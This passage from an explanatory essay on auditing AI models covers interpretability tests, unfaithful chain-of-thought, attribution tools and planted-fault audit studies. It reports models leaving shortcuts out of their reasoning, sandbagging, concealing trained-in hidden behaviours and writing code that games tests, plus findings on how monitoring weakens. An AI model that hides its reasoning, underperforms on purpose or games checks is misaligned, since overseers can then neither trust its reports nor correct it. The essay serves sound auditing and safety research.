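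Their other experiments include a less contrived case. They trained 30 small networks to say whether a sequence of six binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. Only 64 such sequences exist, so the networks gave the same answers to every possible input. Yet the number of internal units needed to carry the answer was two in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. (The threshold for "needed" was a 90% success rate when the researchers transplanted the units' activity from one input to another.)

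### Testing claims about internals

He and colleagues used the same transplant method on language models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They also ran the model on a second sentence, in which Mary gives the drink, and copied the outputs of selected *attention heads* (components that move information between positions in a text) into the run on the original sentence. If the model switched its answer to "John", the selected heads carried the answer.

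The researchers tried this on ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open language model with 144 attention heads. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and all reached 91% to 99% accuracy on the task. One head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. The 30 small networks are stronger evidence that the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, because these ten models had similar scores but not identical outputs.

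The mechanism also changed during training while the score stayed about the same. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. An audit of a model's internals may therefore be out of date after further training, even if the model's scores barely change.

He and colleagues then tested claims about seven larger open models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim was that some set of at most a given number of heads was enough to carry the answer to a task. They recorded the claims and predicted how many interventions the tests would take before they began, and limited the chance of wrongly certifying any one claim to 5%. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested. Each certificate took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number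 was within the predicted range for 89% of them.

The success rate was high partly because the claims were chosen after a pilot had suggested that each one was true. The search and pilot took about 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the certificates. The claims were also narrow, since knowing that two heads carry an answer doesn't explain how the model arrived at it.

Less careful methods can give wrong answers even with full access. A common approach is to measure how well each candidate set of heads works on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set passes the threshold. In one study, He and colleagues tested this approach on claims that were false by half a percentage point, as when the threshold is 90% and the best set works 89.5% of the time. It wrongly accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Near 90%, a success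 rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so with hundreds of candidate sets, one may well pass by luck. The researchers' own method accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the language models.

### Does the difference matter if the outputs are identical?

If two screening models would give the same verdict on every possible application, no applicant would be better off with one than with the other, and nobody would notice if the employer swapped them. Regulators and applicants seem to have little reason to care which calculation produced the verdicts.

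This objection seems right if nobody will change the model, only its results matter, and people know its output for every input, but these conditions often don't hold.

Nobody can check a screening model on every possible resume, so an employer knows only that two models agreed on the resumes it tried, as the experience and graduation models did. Examining the models' internals might help predict what they will do with other resumes.

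*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 270 small models that classified strings of brackets. A model could get every training example right by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tried strings such as ")(", which have as many of each bracket but aren't properly nested. Some models accepted these strings and others rejected them. A few judged a string by its first bracket, a shortcut they did not use on strings like those in training.

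Li and colleagues found that a model's attention patterns on familiar strings helped to predict which rule it would follow on the new ones. Models with heads that tracked breaks in the nesting usually followed the nesting rule. But some of these models followed the rule more closely when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, so the patterns predicted the behaviour without causing it. The researchers also had hundreds of comparable models and knew the possible rules in advance, while an auditor with one commercial model would have neither advantage.

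Models that behave identically can start to behave differently once someone changes them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network came from a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other in the conventional way to copy the first network's output.

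In the bred network, changing certain single weights made the skull wink or open its mouth and left most of the rest of the picture intact. Changing single weights in the trained copy distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are similarly disorganised inside, which would make them harder to adapt, but results from two networks that each draw one picture can't establish that.

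A hiring study gives more practical evidence that internal access can help repair models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of resumes with different signs of the applicant's race or gender. The models treated the groups almost equally when given simple prompts that warned against bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

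Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of open models. They averaged a model's activations for each of two groups and used the difference between the averages as a direction representing race or gender. While the model processed a resume, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction. This cut the bias to below 2.5% in every setting they tested, and usually below 1%, though certain models lost some general ability. Someone with only black-box access could have found the bias but not repaired it this way.

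Some rules cover the reasons for a decision as well as its result. Suppose one model rejects every applicant with a two-year gap in employment. A second model infers from that gap alone that the applicant has probably had a child, and rejects them for that. The two models always give the same verdict, so a rule about unequal results would apply equally to both. But only the second model would break a rule against relying on parenthood, and no one could tell from the inputs and outputs which model that was.

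Karvonen and Marks came close to testing a case like this. They removed the names from resumes and added membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. The models' decisions still differed between the two groups. Prestige or some other feature of the colleges could have caused this, but editing the race direction reduced the difference significantly. Because they had found that direction using separate, artificial examples, the result suggests that at least part of the bias came from the models' inferences about race. They acknowledge that they can't definitively rule out other explanations.

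### More than one explanation can pass the tests

Even complete access to a network may not give a single explanation of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that computes XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search extensively through its possible explanations.

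They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to describe each circuit's units as logical operations such as AND and OR. They found an average of about 536 descriptions per circuit that fitted the units' activity, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a possible algorithm and searching for units that might carry it out. Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that both are not, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where exactly one input is 1. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network. In each match, changing the chosen units had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted, so both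 algorithms passed the test even though they describe different calculations.

Some of these explanations differ only in where they locate the same algorithm, and a small network with spare units might be expected to have many working circuits. But the number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. That is a reason to hope that large models, which do many things, are less ambiguous, but nobody knows whether they are.

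They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or remove a fault may be content with any explanation that works. Someone who wants to know why a model made a decision has more reason to worry if two incompatible explanations pass the same tests.

Investigators can sometimes compare how models work without choosing one explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents six methods of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list and two count its entries. For each method, Sun and Toneva made 100 models, all with at least 96% accuracy, and compared the models' internal activity. On a scale where 1 means two methods are indistinguishable in this comparison, different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with each other and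 0.01 with the counting methods.

The claims that He and colleagues certified don't require a unique explanation either. A claim that some pair of heads can carry an answer is still true if another pair can carry it too. Similarly, an investigator with white-box access to the hiring system might show that removing the model's internal representation of an employment gap reverses the applicant's rejection. Several incompatible accounts of how the model got from the gap to the rejection could still fit that evidence.

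## Does a model's explanation of an answer show how the answer was produced?

The hypothetical employer can't look inside the model to learn why it rejected an applicant, but the employer can get what looks like a reason. It can ask the model to explain the decision, read any reasoning the model wrote beforehand, or run a tool that sends in altered copies of the application and estimates which details mattered.

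The explanation and the written reasoning are more outputs from the model, and the tool infers its estimate from outputs. Any of these may be right, but the employer needs other evidence to know whether it is.

### Asking the model

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates its explanation one token at a time, like the rest of its text. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation that produced the answer.

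Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model's explanation not matching how it produced its answer. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal route estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit from 6 + 9 ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method schools teach: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

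The school method also gives 95, so checking the sum could not have revealed the mismatch. The researchers had evidence that the internal route affected answers. The component that handled 6 + 9 was also active when the model completed the year in a journal citation. When they replaced it with a component for 9 + 9, the last digit of the year changed from 5 to 8.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. Something similar could happen in hiring. People usually explain rejections in terms of skills and experience, so a model that learned from their writing might give those reasons no matter what led to its verdict.

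The example shows that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but not how often. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and at the time, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

### Reading the reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought* and call it *faithful* if it reflects the process that led to the answer.

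Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to show what caused it than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses its earlier text as input when it continues. If a model assessing an application writes that the applicant has no licence, that sentence can affect its decision. But the application is also part of the input, and other details in it can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

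Anthropic's researchers saw a model reason backwards from a suggested answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it couldn't calculate directly, and mentioned that a person had got a final answer of 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked back from 4 to 0.8 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning led to that one instead. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

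An outsider could also have changed the suggested answer and seen that it influenced the result. Because the researchers had access to the model's internals, they were able to identify the backward step from 4 to 0.8 and confirm that suppressing it made 0.8 less likely.

Larger studies use hints to measure how often models' explanations leave out something that influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced the answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models, and checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in each case.

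| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.3% |
| In its answer only | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about 67% of cases, compared with 12% for someone who read only the reasoning. This is strong evidence for reading the reasoning when it is available. But the results varied a lot between models and types of hint, so the employer couldn't assume that its own system would do as well. These cases were also easy to check because the researchers had planted the influence, whereas the employer has no list of the details that might have influenced a real rejection.

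Models can also reach answers through steps that don't support them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents cases in which a model took a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. The researchers asked the models in a separate conversation to judge their own reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, found an illogical step in all 13 of its solutions in which people had confirmed an error. The researchers take results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

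That conclusion seems too strong. Claude also flagged 40 of its 56 other solutions, or 71%. If it had flagged the 13 bad ones at the same rate, the chance of flagging all 13 would have been about 1%, so it probably had some ability to tell the bad solutions from the others. But recognising an error in a later conversation doesn't show that the model recognised it while writing the solution.

### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

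A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't fully explain what caused the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* tested how well a reader could detect features of a model's behaviour, such as whether it was misbehaving. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. The study also found that *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not meaningfully harm monitoring at the scale then used for leading models.

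Newer evidence is less encouraging. According to OpenAI's report on its later model Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

Training can also change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, according to the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

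Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs reflect the real number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google's figures come from one small run that did not contribute to any production model, so they don't show how often its products leave shortcuts unmentioned.

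This kind of accident doesn't always do so much damage. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training, and its investigation concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer was largely persuaded, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have raised.

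Progress in AI may make written reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could have this effect. The first is solving problems without writing out reasoning, and the second is controlling what the written reasoning contains. Some changes to a model's architecture improved the first ability, which also improves as the model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 8 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

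draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing their reasoning down. Companies deliberately lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so this trend would be hard to avoid. But the ability to solve a problem silently doesn't show that a model does so when it has room to write. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, although it still expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

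It may be possible to train in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that has high *mutual information* with its output. This quantity is the amount by which reading the reasoning R reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Earlier training had degraded the reasoning of three models, and the method made it more informative in all three. In models without this damage, the method helped readers predict unsafe responses.

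A model's stated reason can have high mutual information with its answer and still be false. Suppose a hiring model advances half of all applicants. It writes "has the right skills" before every "advance" and "lacks the right skills" before every "reject", but it decides by graduation year. The stated reason is false, but it predicts the verdict perfectly, so its mutual information with the verdict is 1 bit, the maximum for an even split between two verdicts.

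### How explanation tools divide up a score

Post-hoc explanation tools estimate from a model's behaviour which parts of the input influenced the output. *Feature attribution* methods give each part, or feature, a number for its contribution. Two of the best known are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

Suppose a much simpler screening model looks at three features: experience (E), a degree (D) and a licence (L). Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The model advances anyone with at least 50 points. Here are two possible versions:

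- **Additive model:** score = 10 + 20E + 20D + 20L
- **Combined model:** score = 10 + 20E + 40(D × L)

The combined model gives 40 points for having both a degree and a licence, and none for having only one. An applicant with experience but neither qualification gets 30 points from either model, and both reject them.

SHAP compares this applicant with a reference, which here is someone who has all three features and so gets 70 points. It starts with the reference and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how the score changes. The result can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all six possible orders. In general, the contribution of feature i is

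φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S is any set of them that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's.

In the combined model, removing the degree or the licence lowers the score by 40 points if the other is still present, and has no effect if the other is already gone. Each is removed first in half of the orders, so each gets a contribution of −20. Experience gets zero because the applicant and the reference both have it. The contributions add up to the 40-point difference.

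LIME scores altered copies of the application and fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. Suppose it uses all eight possible applications and divides a copy's weight by four for each feature that differs from the applicant's. For the combined model, it then gives experience 20 points, the degree 8 and the licence 8. If all eight applications have equal weight, each feature gets 20.

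LIME ranks experience first under one setting, while SHAP gives it no importance. Researchers call such conflicts the *disagreement problem*. Neither result is wrong, because SHAP explains why this applicant scored lower than the chosen reference, while LIME describes how scores vary among similar applications. A page that only lists "the most important factors" would hide that difference.

SHAP values also depend on the choice of reference. If SHAP compares the same applicant with someone who has none of the three features, experience gets +20 and the other two features get zero. A vendor could therefore correctly tell the applicant either that missing qualifications lowered the score by 40 points or that experience raised it by 20.

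In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) warned about this kind of discretion when the EU AI Act was still a proposal. Disclosing the tool's settings would help, but someone would still have to check the result against the model.

These tools also need much more computation as the number of features grows. An exact SHAP calculation for n features needs up to 2ⁿ scores, which is 8 for three features but more than a billion for 30. A resume has hundreds of words, so in practice the tools test only a sample of the possible combinations, which adds sampling error to the problems above.

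### When different models get the same attributions

SHAP gives the two screening models identical explanations for the rejected applicant, even though the models would treat a new qualification differently.

| | Additive model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 30 (reject) | 30 (reject) |
| SHAP value for experience | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value for the degree | −20 | −20 |
| SHAP value for the licence | −20 | −20 |
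| Score after getting a licence | 50 (advance) | 30 (reject) |
| Score after getting both qualifications | 70 (advance) | 70 (advance) |

An applicant who read "no licence: −20 points" might reasonably expect a licence to raise their score to 50. Under the combined model, they could spend a year getting one and still score 30.

In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is much more general. Their result covers attribution methods that are *complete*, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, and *linear*, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's attributions. SHAP has both properties. For sufficiently flexible types of model, including neural networks, these methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to changes in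 a feature.

This is because a flexible model can behave in many ways near one applicant and compensate elsewhere, so that the attributions stay the same. The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show that attributions for ordinary models are usually useless. Defenders of these tools can fairly point out that real models may behave much better.

The method can also work if more is known about the model. If the employer knew that its screening model was additive, the −20 for the licence would correctly predict the gain from getting one. Nobody can be sure that a large language model is additive, because the effect of one phrase can depend on all the others. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model directly. For the rejected applicant, that would mean adding a licence to the application and running it again.

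### Testing what would change the answer

A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change to the input that would have changed the verdict. The usual aim is to find the smallest such change. Adding either a degree or a licence is enough to change the additive model's verdict, but under the combined model the applicant needs both. This method therefore distinguishes the two models, which SHAP did not.

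Some practical and legal questions are about how a decision would change if the application were different. An applicant may want to know what to improve before applying again. A court may need to know whether an employer would have advanced a woman if she had been a man. Someone with black-box access can investigate both questions by changing the application and running it again. For these questions, a well-run test on the actual system is better evidence than the model's own explanation.

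Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so one run of each version may not be enough. Suppose the system rejects the original application in 60 of 100 runs and the altered one in 40 of 100. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be chance. This would be evidence that the change makes rejection less likely, but it wouldn't prove that the change would have reversed the particular rejection the applicant received.

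The employer can use the same test to check an explanation. If the model wrote that it rejected someone because they had no licence, the employer can add a licence and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the explanation may still be true. In the combined model, the missing licence matters, but adding one doesn't change the verdict for an applicant without a degree. Similarly, a system might reject anyone who has no licence or has a two-year gap in employment. If an applicant has both problems, fixing only one leaves the verdict the same. The employer therefore has to test combinations of changes, and their number grows quickly as more factors are included.

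It can also be hard to change one thing at a time. Replacing a woman's name with a man's leaves other signs of gender in a resume, such as membership of a women's sports team. If the tester removes those too, the resume may lose evidence of leadership or teamwork, which could itself change the verdict.

Even when removing a detail from the input clearly changes the output, the change doesn't show why the detail mattered. Removing an employment gap would reverse the decision whether the model penalised the gap itself or inferred from it that the applicant was a parent. An applicant with a legal right to an explanation might care a great deal which it did.

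Finally, the tester needs the original input and a working copy of the system. Busuioc and colleagues describe how an algorithm that Dutch tax authorities used for childcare benefits disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Victims who tried to challenge it were told that officials could not access its inputs. Without those inputs, the officials could not have changed one detail of a case to see whether the result changed.

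## How well do audits find known faults, with and without access to a model's internals?

An *audit* is a structured search for problems in a model or system. An auditor usually has a harder job than an applicant disputing a rejection, who knows which decision to examine, because nobody has yet reported the faults the auditor is looking for. The audit's success may depend on how much access the maker gives the auditor.

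Researchers can use a *planted-fault test* to measure how well audits find known faults. They put a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. If they also include models without a planted fault, they can measure false alarms.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues started much of this debate in 2024 by arguing that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading private models had worked with black-box access and a few documents. While lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

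They argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Each further kind of access allows tests that depend less on guessing:

| Access | What it adds to an audit |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets, hand-written attacks and automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Attacks guided by the model's token probabilities |
| White-box | Attacks guided by gradients, changes to activations, study of internal mechanisms, and further training |
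| Outside-the-box | Checks of training data, methods and code, and tests aimed at gaps in the maker's own testing |

A *gradient* is the rate at which the output would change if the numbers in a calculation changed slightly. An auditor with the weights can compute it directly and learn which small change to an input would do the most damage. Without the weights, the auditor has to estimate it from many queries. Gradients help most with images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. For language models, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks are competitive with attacks that use the weights.

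Further training, or *fine-tuning*, can reveal abilities that a developer has tried to remove. A model may refuse to give dangerous instructions but start giving them again after training on a few examples. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check whether the ability is gone or only dormant.

Internal access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter people by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. A white-box auditor could check whether the model's activations contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't adapt to it, but a detector can miss information that is present in a form it wasn't designed to detect. If the information is there, the auditor still has to find out whether the model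 uses it.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors choose their tests. If auditors learn that the people who rated answers during training came from a narrow group, they know which social biases to check for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Auditors who have the developer's test results can focus on what the developer didn't test.

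Most of this is an argument about which tests become possible with access to a model's internals. Tests with planted faults can measure how many more faults auditors find with that access, and results so far are mixed.

### An audit that worked from outputs alone

The best result for black-box auditing is in Liu and Yang's (2026) *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependence on others within six months. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. They made three faulty copies of each model, for 32 models in all.

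Each copy had one fault in its *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- **An underestimated group.** The model lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions. This would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** The model treated something that raises the risk after a stroke as though it lowered it.
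- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jumped up or down by 1 above some cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its only tool let it write code that sent invented patients to a prediction model and returned the predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes. Astra audited each model three times and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs on faulty models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it is safer to count this as 23 of 24 faults, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The fault it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

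A short script by Liu and Yang did as well. It also used only queries, and it found all 24 faults. When they wrote it, they knew which three kinds of fault to look for, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of fault, so the experiment doesn't test whether Astra would have found other kinds.

Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the models, and 655 of them (60%) failed. This failure rate understates Astra's reliability, because most of the failed reports described real problems. In 412 of them, the problem was smaller than the check required, and in another 79 it affected only some patients. For the remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, the check did not find the problem in the model at all.

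Astra listed the planted fault first in 68 of its 69 successful runs. That would help an auditor who knew the model had a serious fault. But Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those runs. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model is faulty therefore has to check each report, which requires only more queries.

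The researchers also gave Astra the weights of two neural networks. Astra had to write a formula that imitated each network, and the researchers scored the formula by R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that it reproduced. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without. This is some evidence that the weights add little to a description of a small model. Both networks were clean, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find faults.

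### Language models with hidden habits

An auditor can't test a language model as thoroughly as a model with 25 inputs, because a language model accepts any text. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flattered the user. Another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked.

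The auditor was a software agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied raw-text prompts | 58.0% |
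| Chat and varied prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied opening words that the model had to continue as its reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and results from a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box. In each, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts and ran them on the audited model. The same techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the variety of prompts seems to have mattered more than the techniques.

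White-box tools helped with only some models. On the easiest group to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

One reason was that the agent used the tools badly. When steered towards honesty, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A white-box tool pointed to the right subject by identifying activity related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never worked out what the model was doing.

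White-box tools might do better with a more capable investigator, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest. They also note that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues. But a real fault may be more spread out inside a model than a planted one, which could make it harder to find.

All 56 models in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an audit would wrongly report one in a model that had none. The best black-box tools needed control over the exact text that reached the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An organisation like the invented employer wouldn't have that control if it could only submit applications through a vendor's product.

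False accusations were a serious problem in another planted-fault test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, meaning that they hid abilities during a test. The team had 160 person-hours to find those two and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three of the others.

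The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, which supports the argument by Casper and colleagues for letting auditors fine-tune. But it sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The experiment covered only five models and one team, which is too small to give a reliable success rate.

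### Changing a concept inside the model

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, present a white-box method for a more specific question: does a model's decision depend on something it should ignore, such as gender? A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. Karvonen and Marks used similar directions to reduce bias in hiring decisions, while this method uses them to measure it. Applied to credit scoring, the audit has six steps:

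1. **Describe the setting.** A bank uses a language model to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks.
2. **State the requirement.** An applicant's gender should not affect the rating.
3. **Write the test cases.** The researchers turned 1,000 applicant profiles into text and gave the gender as unknown.
4. **Find the steering vector.** They ran the model on a separate set of sentences with masculine and feminine language and calculated the direction in its activations that best separated the two.
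5. **Steer the model.** For each applicant, they first removed any sign of gender along that direction. They then moved the activations in small steps from the masculine end to the feminine end and recorded the rating each time.
6. **Compare the result with the requirement.** If the ratings change by more than a negligible amount, the model fails.

The fifth step replaces the model's activations h with

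h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where v is the steering vector and v̂ is the same direction with a length of 1. The number ρ is how far the applicant's activations already lie along that direction, compared with neutral text. The auditor varies λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The final score is the slope of a straight line through the ratings plotted against λ, so a model that ignores gender has a slope of about zero.

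The researchers compared this score with two black-box tests. In the first, they changed the applicant's stated gender, and in the second, they replaced it with a first name. The figures below are for the chance of a "bad" rating, in percentage points. A negative number means that the model was more likely to give men that rating.

| Model | Steering score | Difference when stated gender changes | Difference between strongly male and female names |
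|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

An auditor who only changed the stated gender would have thought that Llama was almost unbiased and that Fin-Llama3, a finance model, was harsher on women. The names suggest that steering gave a better picture of both. (The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the steering score is a slope and the others are differences between two groups.)

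The test with names was also a black-box test, so anyone who could query Llama could have found the bias by using names instead of the words "male" and "female". The steering result was useful because it gave the auditor a reason to keep looking after the first test showed almost no bias.

The results for another task are harder to interpret. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based only on something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a legal model, the conviction rate was about 3 percentage points higher for the African American dialect. The steering score for race was about 20, but it fell to about 5 when Cyberey and colleagues derived the steering vector from a different set of texts. When they stated the defendant's race, the model convicted black defendants about 15 points less often than white ones.

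These results could all be accurate, because a model may react differently to a stated race than to one it infers from dialect. But an auditor who reported only the figure of 20 would give a misleading impression of precision. The steering scores did at least agree on the direction of the conviction bias for all four models tested, whereas the two black-box tests disagreed for Saul-7B.

Changing activations might also disturb parts of the decision unrelated to gender. The researchers checked this in the credit task by measuring how much of the variation in ratings came from other facts, such as credit history. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The method still assumes that a concept lies along a single direction, which isn't true of every concept. It also doesn't identify which words in an application made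 the model treat the applicant as a man or a woman.

### What makes a fault easy to find?

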